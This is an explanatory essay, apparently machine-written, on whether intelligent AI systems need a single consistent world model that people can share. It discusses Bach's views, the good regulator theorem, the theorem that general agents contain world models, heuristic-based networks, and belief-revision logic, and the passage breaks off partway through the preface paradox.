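# Should AI systems share a consistent picture of the world with people?

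## What is being proposed?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a *world model* is whatever in a system represents how some part of the world is and how it changes, so that the system can predict or plan. Somebody who expects a glass to fall when it slides off the table has a world model, and so does a chess program that can work out the board three moves ahead. Researchers disagree about how far today's AI systems have such models, and about what a good one would be like. One view of what a good one would be like joins two claims:

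- An intelligent system must fit each new piece of information into one consistent model of reality.
- That model should be one that people can recognise and relate to.

We can call these the consistency claim and the sharing claim. The "must" in the first is about what intelligence requires, and arguments or experiments could refute that claim. The sharing claim uses "should" because it is about what people ought to want from the machines they build, and a machine could violate it no matter how intelligent it was. The two claims are easy to confuse because people tend to assume that anyone who thinks clearly about the world will end up seeing roughly what they see.

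### Consistent, accurate, shared

Much of the argument over both claims depends on a few words that writers use loosely. *Consistency* is the absence of contradiction among the things a system holds or says. *Coherence* is consistency plus mutual support, meaning that what the system holds in one place constrains what it holds elsewhere. *Accuracy* is agreement between a model and the world. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a model divides the world into. A street map's ontology, for example, includes streets, stations and parks but not water pipes. A *shared model* is the part of a system's world model that people can map onto their own and check.

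A city map can be consistent and still be false. Suppose a planning office draws a map with a ring road around the city. Every side street meets the road at a proper junction, and all the distances add up. Then the money runs out and nobody builds the road.

Now suppose a surveyor correctly records every junction in the real city, but as a table of numbers. She measures positions in a unit of her own, from a starting point only she knows, and uses codes instead of street names. A machine could route taxis with this table, but no visitor could use it to find the station.

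A tourist leaflet might have the opposite problem. People recognise the cathedral, the river and the station at once because the leaflet calls them by the names everybody uses, but it contradicts itself by showing the station north of the river on the main map and south of it on the inset.

A perfectly accurate map must also be consistent, because the real station is on only one side of the river and a map that shows it on both sides is wrong somewhere. A consistent map can still be inaccurate, as the ring road shows, and it can also lack coherence. For example, an atlas with one sheet per district, no common grid and no overlap contains no contradiction, since no street appears on two sheets, but readers can learn nothing about the neighbouring sheets from a correction to one.

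Neither claim explicitly requires accuracy. A system could satisfy both, with a consistent picture of the world that people find familiar, and still be wrong. The consistency claim might avoid this problem because it includes the phrase "each new piece of information". If information keeps arriving from outside, a false model should eventually predict badly.

### Bach on the consistency claim

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who has made versions of the consistency claim in interviews since 2021, thinks about accuracy in roughly this way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), a podcast conversation with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, he described a mind as a system that predicts information by coming up with a global model, which makes the information explainable. For Bach, a model consists of quantities that can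 each vary within some range, and of computable relationships that restrict which values can occur together. Some quantities take their values from outside, through the senses. The model succeeds when it makes the next values predictable. Bach doubts that anyone can know the truth about external reality the way one can inside a formal system, but he thinks one can establish whether a model predicts.

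Coherence requires relationships in which values restrict one another, so Bach is asking for more than freedom from contradiction. In Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), he applied the idea to understanding, which he described as relating the patterns one sees or reads about to one's model of the universe. For example, a blip on the retina has meaning only through its relationship to blips at other places and times. The brain uses many such relationships to build a scene of people talking in the sun. A blip with no such relationship is noise. (An observation that contradicts the model must at first look much like noise, and a mind needs some way to tell the two apart.) The model also has to cover more than what actually exists now. A reader can follow a story set on another planet by using what she learned as a child from interacting with this one.

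Bach's fullest argument for a global model comes from control theory, in another 2021 conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach*. A thermostat needs no model, because it only compares the current temperature with the set temperature and acts on the difference. A controller that has to keep the difference small over a long time must predict what will happen, so it needs a model. Bach then claims that if the controller has complicated enough goals, enough capacity and enough feedback from its sensors, its task becomes to model the whole universe it is in, including itself. The earlier steps are hard to dispute, but the case for a global model depends mostly on this last step, from a model to a model of everything, which Bach asserts more than he argues for.

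He made a second argument, about competition, in the Future of Life Institute conversation. To act at all, an agent must be committed to some things being the case rather than others. Until it has made these commitments consistent and combined them into a global model, it probably does not know what it is doing, and systems that can see where it is deluded will outmodel it. This argument is mainly about an agent's goals. It applies to the agent's factual beliefs only to the extent that confused goals and confused beliefs occur together.

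Bach complained that the AI of the time fell short of this standard. A language model is a program, nowadays a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and can write by picking one word after another. Engineers train it by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known example when Bach spoke to Fridman. Bach thought its results were amazing and rejected the view that it could not deal with meaning at all. But when Fridman called its text consistent, Bach objected that it "loses coherence at some point".

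In the same conversation, Bach described two limitations that suggest why. GPT-3 could take in only about two pages of text and forgot everything beyond them. It was also trained to predict what comes next in typical text, whereas people, he said, first seek "causal closure", a picture without gaps in its chains of cause and effect. A person reading a difficult book will think back to earlier pages, consult another book or ask somebody. Bach held that AI systems would eventually have to do something similar, performing experiments on the world to try to become fully coherent. He said the models of the day were already superhuman in some ways and "laughingly incoherent" in others.

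Bach was describing GPT-3, which is now an old model. Later models can read far more than two pages at a time, but only experiments can show whether the incoherence went away along with the short memory. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bach repeated that GPT-3 was not completely coherent, but said he could not predict its limits if somebody gave it enough computing power.

Bach's present view keeps the core of the claim but loosens it in two places. In *EP 334 Worldviews* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, he still defined intelligence as the ability to make models, typically in the service of control, and said he needed to go as deep as he could to have a coherent model of reality. But once he has that model, he doesn't need to use all of it and can act on a much simpler one. When he drives tired, he sees two blobs of light ahead instead of a car, and if the blobs move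 apart, he is getting closer and must brake.

The other way to loosen the consistency claim concerns how a model becomes coherent. Regions of the brain model different parts of reality, and something has to make the parts fit together. Bach compares this to a blockchain, where many computers keep copies of one ledger and have to agree on which wallet contains each token. He conjectures that consciousness is a process like this. He says a Waymo self-driving car does not need it, because training has already made the parts of its model agree. If he is right, a system may have a consistent model without reconciling new information as it arrives, and the claim's words "must fit each new piece of information" are too strong for some machines that drive very well. Bach adds that the car, unlike a person, does not learn new skills on the road, so one could still say that it is not fully intelligent.

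### From consistency to sharing

Some of what Bach says suggests that a machine with a consistent model of the world would end up with the same model as ours. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he denied that knowledge is subjective, arguing that it will be the same for every mind with the same capacity to process information and build models. He also suspected that there is something like an optimal model, on which minds with enough processing power and fine enough perception might converge.

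Neither remark helps the sharing claim much. The first covers only minds with the same properties, and a machine need not have the same properties as a person. The second concerns the optimal model, which Bach thinks humans have not reached. A machine that reached it first would have a better picture than people have, and quite possibly one they could not follow. He also holds that the division of the universe into things comes from the mind, which divides it according to what stands out to it and what makes for a compact description. Two minds with different senses or purposes could therefore divide the same world differently, and each could be consistent.

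Bach ended that conversation by worrying that people might build something that has "a different relationship to reality than us" and does not need them. He thought that anyone who tries to align themselves with a system that understands the conditions of their existence better than they do will probably have to ask it what to do, and he said he did not know how to solve this. The sharing claim is one possible response to this worry, but Bach does not say in that conversation or in the 2026 interview that an AI system must share the human picture.

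A further question is whose picture AI systems would share. Bach told Rutt that the two of them live in slightly different simulations, each generated by a different brain, and that people can nevertheless synchronise their models to a surprising degree. Bach has aphantasia, so he sees no conscious image when he imagines an object. He reports that most people with the condition discover it very late in life, having taken instructions to "visualise" something as a metaphor. People evidently manage to talk, trade and raise children despite differences this large. They rely on the overlap between their pictures and on the common ground that builds up in conversation (what each person takes for granted and assumes the other does too). A sensible version of the sharing claim would require only that a machine's picture overlap with people's, and that people can check the overlap.

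### Understanding as a relation

Bach treats having a model and understanding as interchangeable, and other researchers would object. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so the question is always "Does S understand T?" and both S and T must be specified. S might be language models in general, one particular trained model, that model with internet access, or a model and the person prompting it together. T might be English syntax, a programming language or another person.

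They then set out rival accounts of the relation without choosing between them. On a model-based account, understanding consists in S's internal model, while on an ability-based account it consists in what S can do. Either account can include further requirements, for instance that S got its model or ability through the right causal contact with T, or that S has certain experiences.

Two imaginary programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on the test that Chen and colleagues imagine, EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP 83%. A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands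 falling objects better. One who treats performance as indirect evidence of what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table, for which LOOK-UP has no answer.

The pair also illustrates coherence better than a map does. The table's entries do not contradict each other, and the table may well be more accurate than EQUATION for the times it lists. But its entries do not support each other. Changing the distance for two seconds leaves the distance for three unchanged, whereas changing *g* changes every prediction that EQUATION makes. Someone who agrees with Bach should say that EQUATION has, on a small scale, what a mind needs, and should accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is compatible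 with that loss. Some point out that scientists learn a great deal from frictionless planes and other useful falsehoods. Their opponents reply that when an idealisation helps, the help does not come from the false part.

In these terms the consistency claim is a model-based one in which T is reality as a whole. The sharing claim reverses the relation. Chen and colleagues observe that S can be a person and T an AI system, and that much work on explainable AI aims at this sort of understanding. Some of that work tries to give people a mental model of the system's internal workings, and some tries to let them answer "what if" questions about its outputs. The sharing claim requires more than the ability to answer such questions. A dispatcher might learn to predict every route that the surveyor's table produces and still not recognise the table as a description of her own city.

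Both claims depend on being able to tell what model a machine has, and that is difficult. If a language model has a world model, it is an *implicit world model*, one that engineers did not write in and that researchers must infer from the system's behaviour or from its *representations*, the patterns of numbers inside a trained network that stand for inputs or concepts. Researchers have tried this with systems trained on board games and taxi routes, among others. Chen and colleagues warn that the methods apply only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. Finding the right pattern would also not be enough, because the pattern might not affect what the system does. They compare this to a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it.

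Even when a system has a working model of one domain, such as taxi routes, they leave open how accurate and coherent that model must be, and whether it can stand alone or must connect with more general knowledge. The consistency claim requires that connection in every case, so whatever the system learns about taxi routes must fit with the rest of its picture of the world.

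## Does an intelligent system need a single model of the world?

Bach's argument from control starts with the claim that a good controller needs a model and concludes that a good enough one needs a model of everything. Researchers have been trying to prove the first claim since 1970, and in 2025 a group at Google DeepMind largely succeeded for one precisely defined kind of agent. Their proof does not show that the agent has a single model, because an agent can choose as if it had a good model of its surroundings even when its inner workings are a jumble. Scarce memory and changing surroundings seem to push a system towards one tidy model more than the need to act well does.

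### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered devices that keep something under control in spite of disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The bird and the gun are the system, the events in the hunter's brain are the regulator, and together they determine whether the shot hits. In general, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator responds with *r*, and the two together fix an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of spread that is zero if the same outcome always occurs. (By this standard a hunter who misses every time is a perfect regulator.)

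To prove this, suppose that a best-possible regulator sometimes answers the same state with *r*₁ and sometimes with *r*₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common would improve the regulator, because it would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. But a best-possible regulator can't be improved, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest, which leaves a function from states of the system to responses. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, so far as it keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

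This conclusion goes well beyond what the proof establishes. Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators are equally good without being models, though they are more complicated than they need to be. A function from states to responses also need not resemble what people normally call a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a device that copies its input to its output would qualify as one. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it has no need to reconstruct that state.

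Wentworth then describes conditions under which a regulator would have to keep a model. In his example, a scout explores a valley and writes a note for a commander. Tomorrow the commander will learn her task, which might be to cross the river, find water or hide, and she will have only the note to guide her. If the scout knew that she would need to know only whether the bridge is standing, one word would be enough. Since he doesn't know the task, the note has to contain whatever could matter to any of the possible tasks. If paper is also scarce, the note should contain nothing else. Wentworth proves that when the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest note that still allows the best decisions encodes exactly the probabilities that the scout's observations justify.

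A note like that counts as a model, and as a single one because it serves every task. But it is unified because the scout has little paper. With unlimited paper, he could hand over everything he saw, unsorted, and leave the commander to search through it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as sensor readings come in. This includes the many systems that artificial life researchers have built that work with no apparent model, and so seem to refute Conant and Ashby. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's description as much as of the device. A device with only one internal state can "believe" only one thing, such as that the temperature is somewhere in the acceptable range. If this counts as having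 a model, a system can have one that represents very little about its environment.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what must be true of an agent that can achieve many different goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the current state and chosen action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A goal names states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the number of steps in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine by a series of steps or finding an engineer and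 alerting her.

Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is fairly competent and does not choose at random. Fairly competent means that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. It does not matter how engineers built or trained the agent, or whether its preferences are rational in the economist's sense. They then show how to use the agent's choices alone to work out the environment's transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state).

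To see how this works, suppose that a robot works in a warehouse with a stiff door, which opens with an unknown probability *P* each time the robot pushes it. We cannot look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch its first move. We offer it two ways to succeed:

- Switch on your lamp, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Sound your horn, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

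The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so its only decision is which side of the bet to take. When *k* is small, it should sound the horn. As we raise *k*, "at most *k*" becomes more likely, and at some point the robot should switch to the lamp. If *P* is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect robot switches at *k* = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from this *k* and divide by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.25 for *P*. A robot that only has to do half as well as the best might switch at two, three or four. We can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

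The more pushes the goal involves, the more precisely the switch locates *P*. A goal with *N* pushes has depth 2*N* + 1, because each push takes two steps (going to the door and pushing it, then getting the required result) and the lamp or horn adds one more. Writing *P̂* for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door with *P* = 0.3, the formula gives these limits on the error:

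| Pushes | Goal depth *n* | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | no limit (the bound exceeds 1) |
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

The bottom right corner of the table is surprising. A robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but on goals two thousand steps deep, must still have the door's odds right to within five percentage points. This limit on the robot's error is less informative for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the limit for a good robot on the deepest goals in the table would be about 0.001, as large as the probability itself, so the robot could be quite competent without having learned that the door ever opens.

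The result holds only for agents that pursue goals with more than one step. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs to know that pushing the door works better than pulling it, but not how often either works. To prove this, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices are compatible with any value of *P* from 0 to 1, and no procedure can estimate *P* from them, even roughly.

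Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. When agents had learned from only 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities were wrong by about 0.16 on average, and using deeper goals barely helped. With 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 on the shallowest goals to 0.031 on the deepest. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the guarantee no longer applied. But these agents had explicit models, which they learned from experience and used for planning, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. The theorem is the only support for the claim that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

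*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the theorem's assumptions. First, agents may choose at random, provided they do more than half as well as the best. The threshold matters because a robot that tosses a coin between lamp and horn always does at least half as well as the best, but its choices reveal nothing. Second, agents no longer need to see the state they are in, so the result covers even a robot that sees nothing at all. Such a robot can wander until it happens to reach the door and push it, possibly without detecting that it has achieved its goal. Nothing penalises it for taking a long time, so only the initial choice between lamp and horn requires any knowledge.

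Cifuentes points out that the oddity comes from defining goals by the true states of the environment. If we define them by what the agent observes, the result fails, and an agent can be perfect without knowing the underlying world. How much one could still recover in that case is an open problem. This matters because a robot or language model learns from sensor readings or text, not from a list of the world's true states.

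### From a model to a single model

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent only on which actions work is not a way to avoid world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites their theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is true if a world model is information that an outsider could extract from the agent's choices. In this loose sense, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, even a bare rule for choosing actions can contain a model. But the theorem does not show that an agent must have a separate component that simulates the environment. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

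The proof doesn't show that the model is unified either. The procedure recovers one transition probability at a time, and the robot might use one mechanism for bets about the door and an unrelated one for bets about the lift. Competence limits contradictions only indirectly, because the true probabilities are consistent with one another and estimates close to them can't contradict one another very much. How strict this limit is depends on how demanding the agent's goals are. Suppose a push has five possible results, each with a true probability of 0.2. The five estimates should add up to 1, but for a good robot (δ = 0.1) and goals with ten pushes, the bound allows any total between about 0.33 and 1.67. With a thousand pushes, the total must lie between 0.93 and 1.07.

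A giant table with the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. It would be a much larger version of LOOK-UP, the program for falling objects. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical system could store such a table for deep goals. This storage limit, like the scout's shortage of paper, is a good reason to expect capable agents to compress what they know, but Richens and colleagues do not use it in their proof.

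The procedure supports the sharing claim even less. The experimenter chooses the states that define the goals, such as the door being open, and the recovered probabilities refer to those same states. The procedure can therefore show how well an agent predicts things that people have names for, but not whether the agent itself divides the world that way.

The theorem also does not support Bach's step from a model to a model of everything, because it concerns one finite environment with fixed rules. An agent that is competent in two environments must have a model of each, but the two models need not be related unless some goal involves both environments.

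### Rules of thumb

For a long time the main opposition to world models came from robotics. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, argued in the late 1980s that "the world is its own best model", since a robot can look around instead of consulting an internal map. But looking only reveals whether the door is open now. To choose between long plans, the robot also needs knowledge of what its pushes are likely to achieve, which is the kind of knowledge the theorem is about.

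A newer objection comes from people who have looked inside trained networks. In 2025, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reported that instead of world models, today's systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics," which are large collections of disconnected rules of thumb. Each rule is good for particular situations, and some contradict others.

The best-studied case is a small network that researchers trained on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had told the network that there was a board, yet researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with over 99% accuracy. This impressed Melanie Mitchell, who writes about the research in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) as a sceptic who partly changed her mind. In 2024, a group of students looked at how the network works out the position and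 found individual neurons that seem to follow very narrow rules. One neuron, for example, treats square B4 as empty if no move to B4 appears before the move to A4. Some of these rules are wrong in some positions, and some conflict, but together they almost always produce the right board. Mitchell cautions that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed the students' report. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers similar evidence from arithmetic. It sorts neurons in a language model by the rule of thumb each one seems to apply, such as favouring answers within a certain range.

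I see no reason in the evidence to choose between saying that the Othello network has a model of the board and saying that it has a loose collection of rules.

 

The network's combined activity represents the board accurately, even though the rules that produce it conflict with one another. So the rules-of-thumb account does not refute Richens and colleagues. If a bag of rules leads to good choices on deep enough goals, it contains a world model in their sense.

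Simple arithmetic suggests that such a system could perform well despite its contradictions. If 101 rules each give the right answer 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. That is not good enough for long tasks, because at 98% accuracy per step, a system gets through fifty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. But with 1,001 such rules the majority is almost never wrong, and a large language model has room for an enormous number of rules.

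Outvoting mistaken rules works when the rules fail independently. But when the surroundings change, many rules that relied on the old surroundings fail together, and outvoting no longer helps. Quanta describes a network that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. Mitchell makes a similar point about Othello, where rules about particular squares would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board.

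The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For instance, if a factory's warning light and motor always change in the same step, an agent could achieve every goal there without knowing whether the light stops the motor or the stopped motor turns on the light. If somebody removed the bulb, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the motor would still stop.

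Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because they cannot rely on millions of special rules. Their working memory is small, their thinking is slow and uses energy, and their environment keeps changing. She suggests that engineers may have to constrain and challenge machines in similar ways to make them think more abstractly. If she is right, a machine with a vast memory and a task that rarely changes has little need for a single model, even if it seems intelligent.

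### Capability without a visible model

Critics have often treated the lack of a proper world model as a crippling defect. Marcus's *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* uses chess, including an illegal sideways pawn move, to argue that language models cannot build adequate world models and keep them updated as things happen. The obvious reply is that language models have become far more capable anyway, without anyone first having to find a unified model inside one. If internal contradictions were as damaging as the consistency claim suggests, progress should have stalled.

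This progress could also mean that the world models already exist and researchers have not learned to recognise them. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that a language model already has a very good world model, but people don't really understand how it works. She did not think this was enough, because such a system cannot continuously take in new input and update its understanding. She considers solving that problem necessary for human-level general intelligence.

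The failure to find a unified model is only weak evidence that none exists, because methods for looking inside networks are so limited. But the reply seriously weakens the strong form of the consistency claim, which says that a system needs a fully consistent picture of the world before it can act intelligently. It does less to weaken the idea that capable systems need accurate information about their surroundings. If something like the theorem holds outside the idealized environments it covers, systems that succeed at longer tasks must make choices that fit the world more closely, however they work internally.

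We cannot tell from a system's success at many separate tasks whether the knowledge behind them is connected. A company's sales office and warehouse can keep conflicting stock lists for years and both do good work, until a customer orders something that appears on only one list. Similarly, disagreements between a system's separate models hurt its performance only on tasks that draw on more than one of them, and the overall effect depends on how common those tasks are.

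## What would consistency require, and can a finite system meet it?

Suppose a company's sales office and warehouse keep conflicting stock lists. Telling staff to make the lists agree doesn't settle which list is wrong. It also doesn't settle whether someone has made a mistake by not doing the sum when the office list gives a total of 40 chairs and the warehouse list puts 25 in one aisle and 12 in the only other. Logicians and philosophers have turned questions like these into precise requirements on a body of beliefs. No physical system could meet the strictest requirements for more than a small number of beliefs, and a careful thinker can have good reasons to break even the weakest.

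### Contradictions and consequences

The weakest requirement is that the beliefs contain no contradiction. This is harder to check than it sounds, because beliefs can conflict as a group even if no two of them do. "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carla" and "Carla is older than Ann" cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so comparing beliefs two at a time would miss the contradiction. A hundred beliefs form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 10³⁰ groups of all sizes, and any of them could contain a contradiction.

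A stricter requirement is to accept everything that follows from what one believes. Logicians call a collection of beliefs that contains all its own consequences a *belief set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this an unrealistic idealisation. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also have to believe that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, that Shakespeare or Napoleon wrote it, and so on without end. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore treated a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, rather than what she actually believes. If she accepts the axioms of arithmetic, her commitments include theorems that nobody has proved yet. When somebody proves one, she has to accept it or give up an axiom.

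Contradictions are far more serious for a system that accepts every consequence of its beliefs, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the system believes both that the shop is open and that it is not open. The first belief implies that either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese. But the shop is not open, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps would lead the system to believe everything. People who contradict themselves don't believe everything, so they must be failing to draw some of the consequences of their beliefs.

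### Degrees of belief

Most beliefs come in degrees. David Christensen begins *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* by observing that he expects to eat sausages tonight and expects the sun to set, but is much less confident about the sausages. He suggests that logic should constrain confidence as well as belief. Believing P while disbelieving "P or Q" would be a mistake, and being more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to be the same sort of mistake.

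*Probabilistic coherence* extends this idea to all degrees of belief. It requires them to obey the rules of probability: each is a number from 0 to 1, logical truths get 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probabilities of A and not-A must therefore add up to 1.

The best-known argument for obeying these rules is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the first half of the twentieth century. Suppose a system gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.60, and will buy or sell a ticket that returns 1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the probability it gives that claim. If a bookmaker sells it a ticket on each, the system pays 1.20 and gets back 1, because exactly one ticket wins. It loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If the two probabilities were 0.40 instead,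 the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the system for 0.80 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and the system is safe from this one only if its two prices add up to 1.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits David Lewis with a similar argument for *conditioning*, a rule for how beliefs should change. When a system learns E, its confidence in S should become the confidence it already had in S on the supposition that E is true.

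To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose that a weather program thinks there is a 20% chance that the barometer will fall overnight, and a 50% chance of rain if it does. But the program is set up so that if it actually sees the barometer fall, its confidence in rain will jump to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets, with prices that Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses for the same purpose:

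- Tonight, the program pays 0.02 for a ticket that returns 0.10 if the barometer falls.
- Also tonight, it sells a ticket on rain for 0.50, on the understanding that the sale is off if the barometer doesn't fall.
- Tomorrow, if the barometer has fallen, it buys a ticket on rain for 0.60.

The program loses 0.02 whether or not the barometer falls and whether or not it rains. If the barometer stays put, the program loses the 0.02 it paid for the first ticket. If the barometer falls, the program gains 0.08 on that ticket but loses 0.10 by selling a rain ticket for less than it later pays for one.

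A system that refuses to bet cannot lose money, and philosophers still argue about whether this defeats the argument. Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports considerable confusion about what he meant to show and whether anyone can make the argument work. The most promising answer is that the loss is a symptom of a fault in the beliefs. A ticket on A and a ticket on not-A are together worth exactly 1. If a system values each ticket at 0.60, its value for not-A implies that the ticket on A is worth 0.40, so it has two opinions about the same ticket even if nobody ever offers it a bet.

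### Making room for new evidence

Conditioning cannot handle evidence that a system had ruled out completely, because probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined. But the consistency claim is most demanding when new information contradicts what a system already believes. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of this kind of change, now called AGM after their initials. It covers beliefs that a system either holds or doesn't, without degrees of confidence.

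Suppose that a traveller walking to a harbour has three beliefs:

- The morning ferry leaves at ten sharp unless there is a storm.
- There is no storm.
- It is now past ten.

She expects an empty quay, but when she turns the corner, the ferry is still there. Her beliefs imply that it has gone, so she has to give up at least one of them. She can't work out which by logic alone. Perhaps the timetable has changed, there is a storm at sea, or her watch is fast.

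In AGM, *expansion* adds a belief and its consequences, *contraction* removes a belief, and *revision* adds a belief while keeping the full set of beliefs consistent. Revising by p means removing not-p and then adding p, written (*K* ÷ not-p) + p, where *K* is the old beliefs, ÷ is contraction and + is expansion.

The traveller has to stop believing that the ferry has gone. Her three beliefs together imply that it has, so she looks for the largest groups of them that don't imply this. There are three, each made by dropping one belief. She selects the best groups and keeps only the beliefs they all share. If she trusts the timetable most and can't choose between the weather and her watch, she selects the two groups that contain the timetable. They share only the timetable, so she keeps it, adds the belief that the ferry is still there, and suspends judgment about the storm and the time. AGM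 applies this procedure to belief sets that include all their logical consequences, which makes the groups enormous, but logicians also use it on short lists like hers.

Choosing which belief to give up depends on a ranking that logic does not supply, which Gärdenfors called *epistemic entrenchment*. He thought that when people have to give up a belief, it should be the one with the least explanatory power and informational value, so they should usually keep a law of nature and drop an isolated fact. A system with a bad ranking could stay consistent while its beliefs became steadily less sensible. For example, someone who refuses to believe that her watch is fast can always find another explanation for why everybody else seems late.

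What AGM does supply is a set of conditions on the result:

| Condition | What must hold after the system learns p |
|---|---|
| Closure | It accepts everything that follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | It believes p |
| Inclusion | It believes nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs together with p |
| Vacuity | If its old beliefs did not rule out p, it keeps all of them |
| Consistency | Its beliefs are consistent, unless p contradicts itself |
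| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent ways of stating p have the same effect |

A procedure satisfies all six if and only if it works as the traveller's did, by selecting from the largest surviving groups and keeping what the selected groups share.

Success is the most controversial condition. It requires a system to accept the newest information over its existing beliefs, however implausible that information is, whereas the traveller might reasonably decide that she is looking at a different ferry. Later theories allow a system to reject information that is less well supported than the beliefs it contradicts. The consistency claim needs the same amendment, because a system that must "fit each new piece of information into one consistent model" should not have to believe everything it is told.

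Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how coherence differs from mere agreement. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob also believes that the party will support the subsidy, but he believes that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it, so he too expects her to vote for it. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, because his belief about her did not depend on the party's position, while Bob now expects her not to. Before they learned this, asking them only what the party and Smith would do would have revealed no difference between them.

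### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965), published twenty years before AGM, describes a sensible person whose beliefs are inconsistent. An author believes every claim in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, in claims she had been just as sure of, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. She now believes each claim and also that at least one of them is false, and she knows that these beliefs cannot all be true.

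Arithmetic supports the preface. If a book makes 100 independent claims, and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the author should think she has probably made a mistake. With 300 such claims, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%. If being 95% sure is enough for belief, the author of the longer book should believe every claim in it and also believe that at least one of them is wrong.

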